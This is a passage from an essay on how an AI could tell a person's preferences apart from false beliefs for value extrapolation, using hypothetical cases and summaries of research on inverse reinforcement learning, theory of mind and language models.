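### Looking inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann consider what an AI could learn from how a person reaches a decision, as well as from their behaviour. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything he could have except four tens, but he is playing as if he has them. Alice stays in. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing.

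If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could tell whether she wants the money or Bob, even though both motives lead to the same action. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is above half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's confidence and stays in when it is below half, she wants Bob.

An AI might distinguish Cal from Ben in the same way. It could look for whatever in Cal's brain represents the chance of poison, set it to zero in its model of him, and check what the modeled Cal would pay. If that amount fell to zero, the wish depended on the belief. This would be better than asking Cal himself about pure water, because he couldn't refuse to consider the idea or lie.

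But in the poker example, we know that a number is Alice's chance of winning because the programmer named it that, and brains have no such labels. In Cal's brain, the AI might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever he sees a tap, which could be a belief about danger or a feeling of disgust. If the AI turned the pattern off and Cal drank the water, it could still be either, because turning off Ben's disgust would make him drink too. To show that the pattern was a belief, the AI could check whether it also affected Cal's bets and his warnings to guests. That seems reasonable, but it again assumes that bets and warnings express beliefs. Looking inside the brain can make the sensible explanation much more convincing, but the AI would still need assumptions.

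### Inference when people have false beliefs

An AI that makes reasonable assumptions can learn a lot about a person from their behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built an early model that estimates someone's preferences, false beliefs and weaknesses together (*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, 2015).

In their example, a person walks through a small town to find lunch. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. He takes a longer route to the café and eats there. He may have been avoiding temptation. But the longer route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. If he didn't know it was closed, he may have been heading there and settled for the café.

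The program considers many combinations of beliefs, preferences and weaknesses, and calculates how likely the route would be under each one. It assumes that people choose what they expect to be better, with some random error, and that they revise their beliefs correctly when they see something new. The walker's route suggests that he likes noodles if he was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if he knew that the shop was closed. The program can give each of these explanations a probability instead of choosing one.

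Evans and colleagues compared the program's results with human judgement. They showed 31 people one walk and 40 people another, and asked for explanations. For each walk, the three most plausible types of explanation were the same in the program's results and the participants' answers. In a further experiment, 50 people saw someone eat at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that he preferred the café, on the theory that he had twice given in to temptation, and 54 per cent of the participants also thought he preferred it. The participants' figure has a margin of error of seven points, so it is consistent with an even split, and the program's figure was also close to even.

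This is good evidence that the program reasons about lunch roughly as people do. It doesn't show that people are right, and Evans and colleagues wanted future research to find another standard. Human judges also probably understand familiar motives like hunger and temptation better than those of somebody like the grass counter.

Cal is especially hard for this program to interpret because he doesn't revise his beliefs correctly. Suppose the program assumes that he does, and he pays £5 both before and after the test. The test would have reduced a correct reasoner's fear of poison unless he had been completely certain of it, since no evidence can change a belief held with certainty. So the program must conclude either that Cal dislikes tap water itself, or that he was always certain of the poison and would pay only £5 to avoid being sick. The first explanation confuses him with Ben, and the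 second is wrong about both his belief and his fear. If he also keeps paying £5 for the £10 ticket, neither explanation fits, and the program can only treat his behaviour as random error. To interpret Cal correctly, it would have to include the possibility that people ignore evidence.

The AI would then need to know how common such people are. Suppose it assumes one Cal for every three Bens among those who still avoid the water after the test. It asks one of them whether he would drink pure water, expecting 80 per cent of Cals and 10 per cent of Bens to say yes. If he says yes, the odds that he is a Cal rise from 1:3 to 8:3, a probability of about 73 per cent. These figures are invented, and the AI couldn't get real ones by counting Cals and Bens, because it would first need a way to tell them apart.

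### Results from 2025 and 2026

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists draw inferences from people's choices, and find that both fields face the same problem. A person's choices reveal only how much better one option seems to him than another, and many combinations of values and beliefs produce the same differences. They count eleven unknown quantities even when there are only two situations and two possible actions, and the observer has only two probabilities to infer them from.

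Different values can also fit someone's behaviour equally well until his expectations change. Suppose we model a man as getting a bonus whenever he enters a place and losing it, with suitable discounting, whenever he leaves. The bonuses cancel out, so this model predicts the same behaviour as one without them. But if we calculated the bonuses from where he expects each action to lead, they may no longer cancel once his expectations change. Rawat and Rust raise this as a problem for predicting the effects of a new policy. It is just as bad for CEV, because extrapolation changes what people expect. An explanation could match everything Cal has done and still be wrong about what he would want if his beliefs were corrected.

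One way round this is to assume that we know what people want and infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust mention research on professional tennis players, where we can safely assume that the server wants to win. The researchers could then estimate what the players believed about serving in each direction, and argued that distorted beliefs explained their poor choices. The opposite method, which is common in economics, assumes that people's beliefs are accurate and infers what they want. This would misread delusions as preferences. If Cal pays £5 to avoid safe water, the method would assume he knows it is safe and conclude that he dislikes it. Rawat and Rust say there is still relatively little work on whether people choose badly because they can't work out the best option or because their beliefs are irrational.

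*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. It proves that, in its model, an observer could work out both how a person values outcomes and what range of beliefs he holds from how often he would choose each option in every possible pair. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann because the model already specifies how beliefs and values combine to produce choices. The result supports using bets to tell Cal from Ben, provided that they bet as the model requires, which Cal doesn't do if he thinks the bookmaker is part of the plot.

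The AI might also wait for people to learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues consider an observer who watches someone still discovering what is best for him, such as a film fan who tries several genres before realising he loves thrillers. If they assume only that his mistakes become negligible on average, the observer can learn which option is best for him by copying his latest choice, but they prove that no method can reliably learn how much he values the other options. If they instead assume that his estimates approach the truth, and that he chooses better options more often in a specific mathematical way, the observer can learn those values from how often he chooses each option.

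Ann's case fits this research well. An AI that waited until she had read the test results would see her drink the water and correctly conclude that she doesn't mind it. But Cal's mistake never fades, so the longer the AI watched him, the more certain it would become that he really dislikes tap water.

Knowing what someone wants doesn't always reveal what he believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI systems, but its argument applies to anyone whose choices a causal model can represent. It assumes that the observer can see how well each decision turns out by the agent's own standard, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in familiar surroundings. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Two sets of beliefs about blood pressure fit everything the AI had done, but they favoured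 different treatments when another drug held the patient's blood pressure at a fixed level.

In other cases, past behaviour does rule out some decisions, especially when the new situation resembles common past ones. This suggests that an AI could predict what Cal would do with a slightly corrected belief more confidently than what he would do after learning everything, which is the prediction CEV requires.

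### Children and language models

Adults readily explain behaviour by false beliefs, but young children don't. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) discusses why children understand that other people can have different desires before they grasp that others can have different beliefs. One explanation is that understanding a belief requires a child to represent how someone else represents the world, while understanding a desire doesn't. The paper describes a restricted modelling language, memo-junior, that reproduces this pattern. It can describe what people want but lacks the structure needed to describe what they think.

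A three-year-old watching Cal might say that he doesn't like water. An AI that explained all behavior by desires would say the same, and it would mistake every delusion for a preference and preserve it. An AI needs to represent beliefs that differ from its own to describe Cal's mistake.

An AI with that ability may not use it well. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) gave a simulation based on a language model an explicit list of its characters' beliefs, then tested whether it chose actions that showed it had understood what a speaker meant. Accuracy was consistently low, and did not differ significantly between tasks about a person's beliefs and tasks about a person's beliefs about someone else's beliefs. This was one simulation, and newer language models may do much better. But it suggests that an AI could record that Cal believes in the poison and still fail to use this when explaining why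 he won't drink.

People are easier to interpret than language models in that we usually know roughly what they want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we usually know this about animals too, which want things such as food or safety, so we can infer what an animal believes from what it does. With a language model, we may know neither its goals nor its beliefs. With Ann, we can guess that she believes in the poison because we assume she doesn't want to be sick. Such assumptions are least reliable for people with very unusual values, who are also the people CEV is most likely to mistake for deluded.

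A language model trained on what people write would presumably pick up many of their shared assumptions about each other, so nobody would have to specify them by hand. It might recognise Cal's delusion as quickly as his neighbours do. It might also pick up the neighbours' habit of assuming that anyone with an odd taste has something wrong with him, and so misjudge Ben.
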